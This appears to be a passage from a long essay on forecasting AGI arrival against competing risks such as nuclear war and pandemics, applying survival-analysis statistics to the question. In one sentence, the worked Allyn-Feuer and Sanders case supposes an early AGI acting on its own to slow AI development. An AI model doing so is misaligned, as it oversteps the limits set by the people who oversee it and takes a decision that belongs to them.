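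The superforecasters' figure is hard to reconcile with the tournament forecast of 4% by 2100, which also comes to about 0.05% a year. The tournament's question required about 800 million deaths, but this one required only 10 million. The yearly risk of a much smaller disaster should be higher, unless most of the risk comes after 2045. Both figures are rough, because the two samples of superforecasters were different and people are poor at telling very small probabilities apart.

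The median also doesn't show how much the experts differed. A quarter of them gave 1% or less, and a quarter gave 18.5% or more. Someone who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right should use the average of their answers. Given the quartiles, that average must be at least 6% and is probably well above that.

Forecasters who gave high estimates cited wars involving nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons, new military technology and the decline of arms control. Those who gave low estimates cited the lack of any nuclear attack since 1945, the strength of deterrence and better safety mechanisms. Some also thought that killing 10 million people would take a large nuclear exchange aimed at major cities, which they considered unlikely.

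Not every such war would stop AI research. A war between India and Pakistan could kill tens of millions of people while American laboratories and Asian chip factories kept working. Experts outside each specialism gave a median chance of 20% that the main cause of such a catastrophe would be a conflict between Russia and NATO, 20% that it would be one on the Korean peninsula, and 10% that it would be one between China and the United States. These are the wars most likely to hit laboratories, chip factories or makers of memory chips. Counting only these wars leaves roughly half the experts' risk, or 0.12% a year.

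The risk could also change quickly. The median expert thought there was a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and that an invasion would roughly double the chance of a nuclear catastrophe. For someone who holds both views and starts from 5%, the risk would be 10% after an invasion and about 3.3% if 2030 passed without one. So nuclear war is more likely in futures where a war over Taiwan has already cut the supply of chips, and a forecaster who treats the two as independent will underestimate the chance that both happen.

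Other surveys have produced very different rates. Williams and colleagues list one from 2005, in which 79 security experts gave a 20% chance of some kind of nuclear attack within ten years, or 2.2% a year. No attack came, but that is weak evidence against their estimate, which implied an 80% chance of none. *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a report on forecasts by Metaculus, put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35%, which the forecasters thought was close to the yearly risk during the Cold War.

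Forecasters disagree even on narrower questions. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in the following month from a Russian nuclear weapon over London. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports that their answers ranged from 0.02% to 0.000000005%, a factor of four million.

### Natural and engineered pandemics

Forecasters can estimate the risk of a natural pandemic by counting past cases. The influenza pandemic that began in 1918 killed roughly 1% to 5% of the world's population, and no pandemic since has killed as much as 1%. One pandemic that deadly since 1900 gives a rate of about 0.8% a year. In 2021, Marco Marani and colleagues used four centuries of epidemics to estimate the yearly chance of one as intense as the 1918 influenza. Their estimates ranged from 0.3% to 1.9%, depending on the period.

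The tournament's participants expected far fewer natural pandemics that kill more than 1% of humanity. Their forecasts come to about 0.05% a year for superforecasters and 0.11% for biosecurity experts. They had some reason to go below the historical rate, because many victims in 1918 died of bacterial infections that antibiotics can now treat. A rate based on one case is also very uncertain. But faster travel and larger cities help a new disease spread, so a sixteenfold reduction needs more justification than medical progress.

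A pandemic that killed only 1% of humanity might not stop AI research for long. The last pandemic that may have killed 10% was the Black Death in the fourteenth century, which suggests a yearly risk of about 0.15%, before allowing for modern medicine. The superforecasters' estimate of 1% by 2100 works out to about a tenth of that risk per year.

Engineered pandemics have no comparable record, so estimates of their risk rest almost entirely on judgement. Engineered pandemics are also the type of disaster whose yearly rate is most likely to rise.

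### How Clancy derives a period of raised danger

Clancy uses the term "time of perils" for the period after small groups become able to design deadly new viruses. He calculates the yearly rate in each interval from forecasters' answers for 2030, 2050 and 2100 to see whether they expect such a period.

For the years from 2030 to 2050, he takes the chance of no engineered pandemic by 2050 and divides it by the chance of none by 2030. For the biosecurity experts this is 92% / 98.78%, or a 93.1% chance of getting through those twenty years without one, which means a yearly risk of 0.35%. The table shows the results for engineered pandemics that kill more than 1% of humanity.

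| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2030 | 0.25% | 1.22% |
| Chance by 2050 | 1.5% | 8% |
| Chance by 2100 | 4% | 10.25% |
| Yearly rate, 2023–2030 | 0.04% | 0.18% |
| Yearly rate, 2030–2050 | 0.06% | 0.35% |
| Yearly rate, 2050–2100 | 0.05% | 0.05% |

In both groups the rate rises after 2030 and falls after 2050. Clancy then adjusts for the possibility that the world changes so much that old trends stop applying, which he calls leaving the "current epistemic regime". He assumes there will be no engineered pandemics after transformative AI arrives or humanity dies out. A forecaster may give a low chance of such a pandemic by 2100 because she expects transformative AI to arrive first, even if she thinks the yearly risk is high until it does.

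He puts the chance of leaving the regime by 2100 at 3.65% for superforecasters and 30.1% for experts. Dividing the experts' 10.25% by the remaining 69.9% gives a 14.6% chance of a pandemic if the regime lasts. This is too high because it counts only the futures in which the regime survives until 2100. A pandemic could also come before the regime ends, for example in 2040 in a world that AI transforms in 2080. If the chance of leaving is the same every year, the corrected figure is about 12%.

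Finally, Clancy assumes that the rate jumps once. For superforecasters it doubles from 0.04% to 0.08% in 2038, and for experts it roughly triples from 0.18% to 0.53% in 2037. (Some of his tables have 0.58%, but his formula gives 0.53%.) He chose these dates himself, and nobody in the tournament forecast a jump in those years. A later jump has to be larger to produce the same total by 2050. He reports that any date from 2030 to about 2040 gives a rate within 25% of the one he chose.

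Clancy considers this weak evidence for a time of perils. There were only 14 biosecurity experts, and their forecasts differed from one another by more than the predicted rates change over time. The most pessimistic experts' forecasts did not fit the pattern, since they imply that the danger is already high and will fall after 2030. Both groups also expected lower rates after 2050, but Clancy keeps the danger at its raised level. A forecast of AI's arrival in the next twenty years can reasonably use a rising rate, and the timing of the later fall matters less.

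Very few of these pandemics would kill a tenth of humanity. Clancy estimates that the yearly rate of ones that would, even during the time of perils, is about 0.013% using the superforecasters' answers and 0.09% using the experts'.

#### What 11.01% and 41.67% measure

In a note, Clancy gives higher figures for the chance of leaving the present regime by 2100, to allow for disasters that wreck civilisation without killing everyone. They are 11.01% for superforecasters and 41.67% for experts. Each adds the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity to the chance that world GDP grows by more than 15% in at least one year, which he treats as the sign of transformative AI.

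| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, excluding engineered pandemics | 8.26% | 16.67% |
| A year of growth above 15% | 2.75% | 25% |
| Total by 2100 | 11.01% | 41.67% |

Neither total is the risk of a disaster that would stop AI research. More than half of the experts' 41.67% is the chance that transformative AI arrives, so using that total as the chance of pre-emption would count AI's arrival as a disaster that prevents it. The first row also includes catastrophes caused by AI but leaves out engineered pandemics, which a forecaster would want to include. The experts' total combines forecasts from three panels: AI experts on growth, biosecurity experts on engineered pandemics, and experts of all kinds on catastrophes.

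Adding the two chances also assumes that they can't both happen. That is true of extinction and an AI boom, but a world that had lost a tenth of its people could still have a boom. If the two events are independent, the experts' forecasts imply a 37.5% chance of at least one.

For his main results, Clancy instead uses a 2% yearly chance of leaving the regime. AGI accounts for 1.6 percentage points of this, some other major economic change for 0.3, and extinction from causes other than AI for only 0.08, a figure he derives from Ord.

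### Does AI raise the rate?

AI may make disasters more likely well before AGI arrives. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 biology and biosecurity experts estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at solving problems with laboratory experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

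The experts also thought that safeguards could remove most of the extra risk. They put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a similar conclusion using a model based on past attacks and expert judgement. If AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make viruses as complex as influenza and helped them plan attacks, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%.

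The best experiment so far did not find that AI helps novices do the laboratory work involved in making a virus. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks used in reconstructing a virus. Of those with internet access alone, 6.6% completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% of those who also had AI models from mid-2025. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that forecasters' median prediction for the group with AI was 27%. After learning the result, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a later trial found a 25% success rate with AI and 5% without. AI has improved a great deal since mid-2025, so the trial is weak evidence about current models.

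Parry and colleagues' forecasters began at 0.3% even though o3 had already met the condition that was supposed to raise the risk to 1.5%. The two forecasts came from different groups, but they suggest that people don't always change their minds as much as they say they will. A forecaster should therefore hesitate to multiply her own rate by five just because AI has passed a test.

These epidemics are also much smaller than a disaster that would stop AI research, which continued through COVID-19. If AI also made the largest engineered pandemics five times as likely, the experts' estimate of the yearly risk of one that kills a tenth of humanity would rise from 0.05% to 0.27%, more than their estimate for all non-AI catastrophes together. But AI may help novices most with known viruses and help anyone much less in designing a far deadlier one.

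Cyberattacks are more likely to delay AI research than to stop it. In August 2018 a variant of the WannaCry worm stopped several of TSMC's factories, and the company restored most of its equipment within about three days. AI agents could carry out much larger attacks, as the break-in at Hugging Face suggests, but an attack that left buildings and engineers unharmed would probably delay research by months at most. The greater danger may be a false warning of a nuclear attack. The median expert in Williams and colleagues' study said that a nuclear launch based on a false warning would triple the chance of a catastrophe.

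### Would survivors resume AI research?

A disaster that kills a tenth of humanity could delay AI by ten years or end the research for good, depending on how well civilisation recovers. In *The Precipice*, Ord argues that even a collapsed civilisation would probably rebuild. People have founded civilisations independently at least seven times, and survivors would have advantages the first farmers lacked, such as domesticated crops and old iron railings they could reforge.

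The science writer Lewis Dartnell is less confident that survivors could industrialise again. Britain's industrial revolution ran on coal near the surface, and people have since burned most of the coal and oil that is easy to reach. Survivors could use charcoal and water power instead, but he thinks this would be very difficult, at least on the scale heavy industry requires. If he is right, survivors might keep farming and reading for centuries without making microchips.

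Even if civilization recovered, AI research would probably take a long time to return. The first microchips came almost two centuries after the early steam-powered factories. Survivors with good libraries could avoid many past mistakes, but a population of a few million might have too few specialists to run a modern chip industry. Survivors might also decide against building AI, especially if they blamed advanced technology for the disaster.

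A nuclear war in the Northern Hemisphere might leave countries such as Australia and Argentina with working universities and governments but no source of advanced chips. They could keep using the computers they had until those failed. Rebuilding an advanced chip industry might take several decades, though no country has ever tried to do it alone.

The dispute over recovery therefore matters a good deal for a forecast covering the next five centuries, but very little for one ending in 2060.

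### Why survival so far proves little

Humanity's survival through 81 years with nuclear weapons is weak evidence that the yearly risk of extinction is low. The chance of surviving this long would have been 44% if the yearly risk had been 1% throughout, and 92% if it had been 0.1%. Survival therefore favours the lower rate by only about two to one, even if we treat it as ordinary evidence.

Humanity's survival so far may not show that the yearly risk of extinction is low, because nobody could have observed the alternative. If a thousand planets like Earth each had a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and another thousand had a 0.1% risk, about 440 of the first group and 920 of the second would still have people after 81 years. Everyone on the surviving planets would see a history without extinction, so they couldn't work out from that history alone which kind of planet they lived on. Milan Ćirković,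 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this bias the "anthropic shadow" in 2010.

Some philosophers reply that survival is still evidence. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces fifty marksmen and finds himself alive after they have all fired. The prisoner could never have observed his own death, but he should still suspect that they meant to miss. By the same reasoning, people who find themselves alive should think it more likely that their planet is safe, because safe planets survive more often. Even if Leslie is right, his argument only restores the two-to-one advantage for the lower rate.

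The problem is much smaller for disasters that leave survivors. If a nuclear war had killed a tenth of humanity in 1983, most people would have lived to record it. With a yearly risk of 5%, the chance of reaching 2026 without such a war would have been less than 2%, so its absence is good evidence against a risk that high. But the chance would have been 92% with a yearly risk of 0.1% and 85% with 0.2%, so a forecaster cannot use the historical record to choose between the two ends of the tournament's range.

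## Computing the chance that AI arrives before a disaster

A forecaster who has estimated how quickly research may succeed, and how often a disaster might end it, still has to combine the two estimates. AGI's arrival and a disaster are competing risks, which means that whichever happens first prevents the other or changes its significance. If a war permanently ends AI research in 2040, AGI can't arrive in 2045.

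Medical statisticians developed most of the methods because they had to allow for one cause of death preventing another. A patient who dies of cancer, for example, can't later die of a heart attack. *Tutorial in biostatistics* (Putter, Fiocco and Geskus, 2007) traces the subject to the eighteenth century, when Bernoulli studied how death rates might change if smallpox disappeared.

### Counting a thousand futures

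Suppose the hazard rate of AI's arrival, *a*, is 5% a year, and the hazard rate of a disaster, *h*, is 0.5% a year. A forecaster could take *a* from a model of research time and *h* from estimates of nuclear and pandemic risk. The 0.5% is pessimistic, since the 2022 tournament implies only 0.1% to 0.2% a year for a non-AI disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, but it makes the effect easier to see. Suppose also, for now, that every disaster ends AI research for good and that neither hazard affects the other.

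Out of 1,000 possible futures, AI arrives in 50 in the first year and a disaster strikes in 5, which leaves 945. In the second year AI arrives in 5% of the remaining futures, or about 47, and a disaster strikes in another 5, which leaves 893. In the third year AI arrives in 45 more and a disaster strikes in 4. After three years AI has come first in 142 futures and a disaster in 14, and neither has happened in the other 844.

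The cumulative incidence of AI is the probability that it has arrived by a given date, before a disaster. Each year adds the probability that neither event has happened yet, multiplied by that year's arrival hazard for AI. A spreadsheet can do this with different AI and disaster rates for each year, which most real forecasts need.

With ever shorter steps, the sum becomes an integral from the present to time *t*:

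*I*(*t*) = ∫ *a*(*s*) × *S*(*s*) *ds*

Here *S*(*s*) is the chance that neither event has happened by time *s*. If both rates are constant, *S*(*s*) is e^(−(*a*+*h*)*s*), and the integral comes to

*I*(*t*) = *a*/(*a* + *h*) × (1 − e^(−(*a*+*h*)*t*))

The part in the large brackets is the chance that either AI or a disaster has arrived by time *t*, and *a*/(*a* + *h*) is the chance that AI came first. Since AI's hazard is ten times the disaster's, AI comes first in ten cases out of eleven, or 91%.

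There is a 74.7% chance that AI or a disaster has arrived by year 25, made up of a 67.9% chance that AI came first and a 6.8% chance that a disaster did. A forecaster who ignored disasters would put the chance of AI by then at 71.3%.

Multiplying that 71.3% by the 88.2% chance of 25 years without a disaster gives 63.0%, which is too low for the chance that AI comes first. It excludes futures in which AI arrives before a disaster but both happen within the 25 years, such as AI in year 6 and a nuclear war in year 20.

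### Three different median dates

These rates give three medians, and a forecaster could reasonably publish any of them. If she ignores disasters, the median is 13.9 years from now. If she includes them, it is 14.5 years, because disasters prevent AI from arriving in some futures, so the cumulative chance of arrival takes longer to reach 50%. If she considers only the futures in which AI arrives, the median is 12.6 years.

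Surprisingly, the last figure is earlier than the date that ignores disasters, because the later AI is due, the more time there is for a disaster to happen first. The chance of a disaster before AI arrives is 1.5% if AI is due in year 3 and 26% if it is due in year 60. Disasters therefore prevent mostly late arrivals, so the arrivals that remain are earlier on average.

Doubling the disaster hazard to 1% would shorten the median among futures with AI to 11.6 years, with no change in the speed of research. The median that includes disasters would lengthen to 15.3 years. So a date conditional on AI arriving, such as the 2050 given by the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, could get earlier simply because the panel had become more worried about war.

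### Why disasters matter more if AI comes late

Someone who expects slower progress might put the arrival hazard at 1% a year. The table compares the two views, with a disaster hazard of 0.5% in both.

| | *a* = 5% | *a* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| AI eventually comes first | 91% | 67% |
| AI by year 25, ignoring disasters | 71.3% | 22.1% |
| AI by year 25, including disasters | 67.9% | 20.8% |
| Median, ignoring disasters | 13.9 years | 69.3 years |
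| Median, including disasters | 14.5 years | 92.4 years |
| Median among futures with AI | 12.6 years | 46.2 years |

Including disasters moves the median arrival date later by about eight months if progress is fast and by 23 years if it is slow. In the slow case, AI never arrives in a third of futures. If the arrival hazard were lower than the disaster hazard, AI would come first in fewer than half of futures, so the forecast would have no median.

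Over the next 25 years, though, the risk of disaster lowers even the slow forecast only slightly, from 22.1% to 20.8%. Someone who expects AI in the 2090s has good reason to worry about a disaster coming first, but that risk has little effect on her forecast for a question that closes in 2050.

When pre-emption is unlikely, its probability is roughly the disaster hazard multiplied by the average wait for AI. With *a* at 5%, the average wait is 20 years, so the rule gives 0.5% × 20 = 10%, close to the exact 9%. With the tournament's lower disaster rates, the chance of pre-emption is 2% to 4% for a 20-year wait. For a 100-year wait, the rule is less accurate, and the exact formula gives 9% to 17%.

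The expert panel gave a 20% chance of no agreed AGI by 2100. If the panel's dates, which are spread around 2050, imply an average wait of about 27 years, the tournament's disaster rates account for only 2 to 5 percentage points of that 20%.

### Mistakes that medical researchers make

Doctors often estimate risks with the Kaplan–Meier method, which allows for patients who leave a study early. It assumes that these patients face the same future risk as those who stay. This is reasonable if a patient moves to another city, but not if the patient dies of something else.

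*Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data in the Presence of Competing Risks* (Austin, Lee and Fine, 2016) shows the effect in 16,237 people admitted to Ontario hospitals with heart failure. Over the next five years, 5,970 of them (36.8%) died of cardiovascular causes. When the researchers used the Kaplan–Meier method and treated the 4,245 people who died of other causes as if they had left the study, they estimated 43.0%.

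The higher figure estimates how many people would die of cardiovascular disease in five years if nobody could die of anything else. Similarly, the 71.3% chance of AI by year 25 applies to a world without disasters. Austin and colleagues stress that the method overstates the real-world risk even when the two causes of death are independent, so a forecaster can't justify ignoring disasters by arguing that they are independent of AI.

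The error is easiest to spot when the probabilities add up to more than 100%. Putter and colleagues studied 329 men with HIV and asked whether AIDS or a more dangerous form of the virus appeared first. After 13 years, the Kaplan–Meier method gave 56.7% for AIDS and 49.6% for the dangerous form. These add up to 106.3%, which is impossible because only one of them can come first. The correct figures were 40.8% and 37.5%. A forecaster who made the same mistake with the rates of 5% and 0.5% would get a 99% chance that AI comes first within a century and a 39% chance that disaster does.

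*A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* warns that subtracting an event's cumulative incidence from one does not give the chance of escaping every event. If AI has a 67.9% chance of arriving by year 25, the other 32.1% consists of a 6.8% chance that a disaster has already ended the research and a 25.3% chance that researchers are still trying.

Ignoring competing events also distorts comparisons. *An Introduction to Competing Risks in Epidemiology* (Sørensen, Horváth-Puhó and Peacock, 2026) compares Danish patients who had had blood clots in their veins with similar people who had not. Using the Kaplan–Meier method, the ten-year risk of a heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death was 30.7% for the patients and 23.2% for the comparison group, a gap of 7.5 percentage points. After accounting for deaths from other causes, the risks were 23.5% and 20.2%, a gap of 3.3 points.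 The correction was larger for the patients because more of them died of other causes.

A change in one hazard can also look like a change in the other. Among the Ontario patients, those with cancer were less likely to die of heart disease over the five years because cancer killed many of them first. Among patients still alive, cancer made almost no difference to the rate of cardiac death.

The same thing could happen to a forecast of AI. If the disaster hazard rose from 0.5% to 2% a year, the chance of AI by year 25 would fall from 67.9% to 59.0%, even if laboratories worked as fast as before. Someone who saw only the new figure might think the forecaster had become less optimistic about the technology.

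These errors are common even among specialists. Austin and Fine reviewed 40 randomised trials in leading medical journals and found that competing risks could have affected 31. Of those, 24 reported a Kaplan–Meier analysis, and only 5 used cumulative incidence.

Austin and colleagues suggest, as a rough guide, that competing events deserve serious attention once they affect more than 10% of people. With a disaster hazard of 0.5%, a disaster comes before AI by year 25 in 7% of futures if progress is fast and in just over 10% if it is slow. With the tournament's rates, both percentages would be well below 10% at that date.

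### Disasters from which research recovers

All these figures assume that a disaster ends research permanently. To include disasters that only delay research, a forecaster can use a model with three states: progress, interruption and arrival. Putter and colleagues describe a similar "illness-death" model, in which healthy people may fall ill, ill people may recover, and anyone may die. Progress corresponds to health, interruption to illness, and arrival to death, but AI can't arrive during an interruption.

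Suppose that during progress AI still has a 5% yearly hazard of arriving and a disaster still has a 0.5% yearly hazard, but a disaster now moves the world into interruption. Research then has a 5% yearly hazard of resuming, so an interruption lasts 20 years on average.

In one possible path, research progresses for nine years before a severe pandemic interrupts it within the next year. The interruption lasts another twelve years, and research resumes within a year after that. Eight years later researchers are close to success, and AI arrives within the year. The whole path takes about 30 years, of which about 18 are spent on research.

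The forecaster finds the probability of this path by multiplying the chances of its steps. The chance that neither event happens for nine years is 61%, and the chance of an interruption in the next year is 0.5%. The interruption has a 55% chance of lasting twelve years and then a 5% chance of ending in the year after. The chance of eight more years of progress with neither event is 64%, and the chance of arrival in the next year is 5%. The product is about one in 370,000. Any path described this exactly is very unlikely, and the model's forecast comes from adding up the probabilities of all such paths.

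| | Disasters ignored | Disasters interrupt research for 20 years on average | Disasters end research |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI by year 25 | 71.3% | 69.2% | 67.9% |
| AI by year 100 | 99.3% | 98.5% | 90.5% |
| Median | 13.9 years | 14.4 years | 14.5 years |

At year 25, the interruptions reduce the chance of AI more than half as much as permanent disasters do, because many are still going on. At year 100, they reduce it only a tenth as much. The median hardly depends on whether research recovers, because most of the interruptions that affect it are still going on in year 14.

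The average delay is two years, because there is one 20-year interruption for every ten arrivals. About nine in ten futures have no interruption. In the very long run, the share of disasters that are permanent matters most. If one disaster in five ends research and the rest only interrupt it, AI eventually arrives in 98% of futures, compared with 91% if every disaster is permanent.

In the model, the chance of each event depends only on the current state, which statisticians call the Markov property. Once research resumes, the hazard of AI arriving is the same 5% as before, as though the laboratories had reopened with all their chips and staff. An interruption that has lasted fifty years is also as likely to end in the next year as one that has just begun. Putter and colleagues suggest adding states when the past matters. A forecaster could add a state for research after an interruption,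 with an arrival hazard of, say, 2.5%. AI would then take 40 years on average to arrive after the laboratories reopened, instead of 20.

If the arrival hazard changes over time, she also has to decide how to count time around an interruption. The best starting point is probably to stop counting during the interruption and continue from the same point when research resumes, which reproduces the fixed shift described earlier for pauses. Counting the interruption would assume progress that researchers never made, while restarting from zero would ignore everything they knew before.

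### When AI and disasters affect each other

The two hazards are probably not independent, because AI progress might provoke a war, for example by prompting an attack on a rival's data centres. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether the greatest danger lies in the ambiguous period before AGI or in the race to build it. A war in either period could come before AGI arrives.

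Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster is 0.2% until AI is two years away, then jumps to 3%. If AI is due in 5 years, the chance of a disaster first is about 6%, compared with 1% without the jump. If AI is due in 30 years, the chance is 11%, compared with 6%. So people who expect AI soon can't dismiss the risk of a disaster coming first if they also think AI's approach could start a war, because they would face the two dangerous years whenever AI came.

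*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a post on an online forum, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe related to AGI at about 12%. It attributes half of that risk to routes other than losing control of AI, such as nuclear wars and engineered pandemics that AI makes worse. This is one rough estimate, and some of those disasters would come after AGI. Still, it suggests that the link between AI and other disasters could be large.

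Rivalry could also raise both hazards. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* presents an economic model in which dividing the industry among more firms speeds up AGI and makes it more dangerous, because firms move resources from safety to speed. That danger does not belong in *h* because it is an AI catastrophe, but rivalry between states might similarly speed up AI and raise the risk of war.

A single crisis, such as an invasion of Taiwan, might instead slow AI research while raising the danger of nuclear war.

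The direction of the link can matter more than the exact rates. Suppose a forecaster thinks the arrival hazard for AI is equally likely to be 8% or 2%, and the disaster hazard is equally likely to be 0.9% or 0.1%. The averages are still 5% and 0.5%.

| How the hazards go together | AI eventually comes first |
|---|---|
| Fast AI with high danger, slow AI with low danger (a race) | 93% |
| No link | 88% |
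| Fast AI with low danger, slow AI with high danger (a crisis) | 84% |

AI is least likely to arrive before a disaster when slow progress goes with high danger, because a disaster then has a long time to happen. Putting the average rates into the formula gives 91%, which matches none of these cases. The forecaster needs to calculate the chance for each combination of rates and average the results. Over 25 years, the link between progress and danger matters much less, and the chance of AI by then is about 60% in the race and 61% in the crisis.

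### Why history could not reveal the link

*A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* (Tsiatis, 1975) proves that a record of which event came first, and when, can never be enough to determine how the two hazards are linked.

Suppose astronomers could watch a million planets like Earth. Each planet has a date on which AI would arrive if there were no disasters, and a date on which a disaster would strike if there were no AI. The astronomers see only whichever comes first. Tsiatis showed that two independent hazards could have produced exactly the pattern they record, whatever it is. Countless combinations of linked hazards could also have produced it.

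The reason is clearest on planets where a war ended research in year 10. Without the war, AI might have arrived on them at the usual rate. It might instead have arrived on all of them in year 11, and the war broke out because AI was so close. Or an economic decline might have both stalled research, so that AI would have taken another century, and caused the war. The astronomers' records would be identical in all three cases.

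Wrongly assuming that two risks are independent can produce a very large error. In an artificial example by Tsiatis, an animal would have a 37% chance of surviving ten units of time if it faced only one of two causes of death. An analyst with perfect records who assumed that the causes were independent would calculate that chance as 14% if the link between them was fairly weak and 0.2% if it was stronger. Her model would still fit the records perfectly, so a good fit is no evidence that the causes are independent.

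For AI, the size of the problem depends on how many planets suffer a disaster first. With annual hazards of 5% for AI and 0.5% for disaster, AI comes first by year 25 on 67.9% of planets and a disaster comes first on 6.8%. The chance of AI by year 25 without disasters then ranges from 67.9%, if AI would not have arrived by then on any of the planets that had a disaster, to 74.7%, if it would have arrived on all of them. Assuming that AI and disaster are independent gives 71.3%, near the middle of this range.

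*Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks* (2026) describes limits of this kind as wide and uninformative without further assumptions. That is a fair description for slow progress over a long period. With an arrival hazard of 1%, the chance of AI within a century, without disasters, could be anywhere from 52% to 78%. But for fast progress over 25 years, the limits are only seven percentage points apart, which is far smaller than experts' disagreements about the technology.

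Statisticians can narrow the limits if they assume more. Schwarz, Jongbloed and Van Keilegom (2013), in *On the identifiability of copulas in bivariate competing risks models*, showed that statisticians can determine the link from records if it belongs to one of many commonly used mathematical families. They still have to choose the family. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which they can solve the problem using explanatory variables, such as a patient's age. *Identifiability and estimation of the competing risks model under exclusion restrictions* (2023) solves it with exclusion restrictions, which in general are assumptions that some factor affects one outcome but not another.

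On the imaginary planets, such a factor might be the number of large volcanoes, if eruptions caused disasters but had no other effect on AI research. The astronomers could compare planets that have many volcanoes with those that have few. Forecasters have only one planet, on which neither event has happened, so they have to reason about what would link the two, such as how a government would react to a rival's progress.

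If a war did come, historians could check how advanced AI had been just before it. Putter and colleagues note that such a marker gives some information about the link. That information is incomplete, because two countries with equally advanced AI could still differ in how soon they would have reached AGI.

### Which question a forecaster can answer

When AI would arrive without disasters depends on how the world avoids them. If two powers avoided war by signing a treaty that also limited their AI projects, AI would come later than if they avoided war through better systems for detecting false alarms. Putter and colleagues make the same objection in medicine, where removing one cause of death usually changes the risk of others. Ada's median of 2047 assumed that nothing interrupts research, so she would have to specify how disasters were avoided.

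Ben's question, whether AGI will actually have arrived by a given year, has no such ambiguity. The formula for cumulative incidence is correct however AI and disasters are linked, as long as *a* and *h* are the hazards in futures where neither event has happened yet. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* recommends cumulative incidence partly because it avoids the untestable assumption of independence.

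But a forecaster can reintroduce the independence assumption by accident. She does this if she takes *a* from a survey whose respondents were told to assume that science would continue undisturbed, and then adds a disaster hazard from another source. If wars tend to break out when AI is close, the survey's arrival rate will be too high for the futures still at peace in 2035.

Researchers could ask experts for the right rates directly. For example, they could ask experts to suppose that at the start of 2035 AGI has not arrived and no disaster has stopped research, and then to estimate the chance of each happening during that year. Asking the same two questions about 2030, 2040 and 2050 would provide most of what the calculation needs, and experts would not have to imagine a world in which disasters cannot happen.

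## A worked case of derailment risks in a forecast of AGI by 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, are among the few forecasters to give separate probabilities for war, regulation and the other events that might stop AI from arriving on time. They multiplied ten probabilities and got a 0.4% chance that "transformative AGI" would arrive by 2043. Ari Allyn-Feuer managed AI products at the drug company GSK. Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI who had done well in several forecasting competitions, including the 2022 tournament on existential risks. They wrote the paper for a contest held by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance between about 10% and 45%.

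### The definition and the ten factors

The contest defined AGI roughly as AI that can quickly and cheaply learn nearly all valuable tasks and do them for no more than a human would cost. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to include physical work. They also required the AI to be in use on a large scale by the start of 2043, at no more than $25 an hour, including the cost of training and any robot bodies. A human-level AI that wrote bestsellers and advised governments would not count if it cost too much to run, and neither would an AI that could do every office job but couldn't do plumbing.

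Each percentage in the table assumes that the steps above it have succeeded.

| Factor | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 85% |
| AGI learns faster than humans | 40% | not needed |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | 90% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% | 99% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 90% |
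| No derailment by AI-caused delay | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 90% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by depression | 95% | 98% |
| All ten | 0.4% | 41% |

For 2043, the five technical factors multiply to 1.06% and the five chances of avoiding derailment multiply to 38%. Removing every derailment risk would raise the total only from 0.4% to about 1.1%, so the low result comes mostly from the technical factors. But if a forecaster was more optimistic about the technology and gave the technical steps a 60% chance, the same derailment risks would lower the forecast from 60% to 23%.

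Most of these derailments are delays that count as failures only because the forecast ends in 2043. With a 2100 deadline, the chance of avoiding them all rises from 38% to 72%. In an online discussion of the paper, Sanders guessed that the overall probability of AGI by 2053 would be about 3%.

### Where the derailment figures come from

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that their figures for regulation and AI-caused delay are guesses. They point out that people have held back other technologies despite knowing how to use them, such as nuclear power and human cloning, and they expect governments to act as AI threatens jobs and national security. AI-caused delay would happen if an early AGI, still too expensive to be transformative, warned people to slow down or itself acted to slow development.

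They give more evidence for the war figure. They estimate a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042 and a 75% chance that such a war would delay transformative AGI past that year. Multiplying these gives a 30% chance that war derails AGI development and a 70% chance that it doesn't.

Most of the 40% comes from the risk of war over Taiwan. In July 2021, six superforecasters gave a median 14% chance of a conflict between China and Taiwan killing at least 100 people within five years. If that risk stays constant, the chance of such a conflict within fifteen years is 1 − 0.86³, or 36%. A clash that killed 100 people might fall well short of an invasion, so 36% may be too high for a war that stops chip production. But the fifteen years end in 2036, and continuing the same rate to the end of 2042 gives 48%.

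The forecast also used polls in which about 8% of international relations experts predicted a military conflict over Taiwan within a year. Treating that share as a yearly probability gives a 71% chance of conflict over fifteen years. But the share of experts who predict a conflict is not the probability of one. For example, if every expert thought the chance was 20%, none would predict a conflict.

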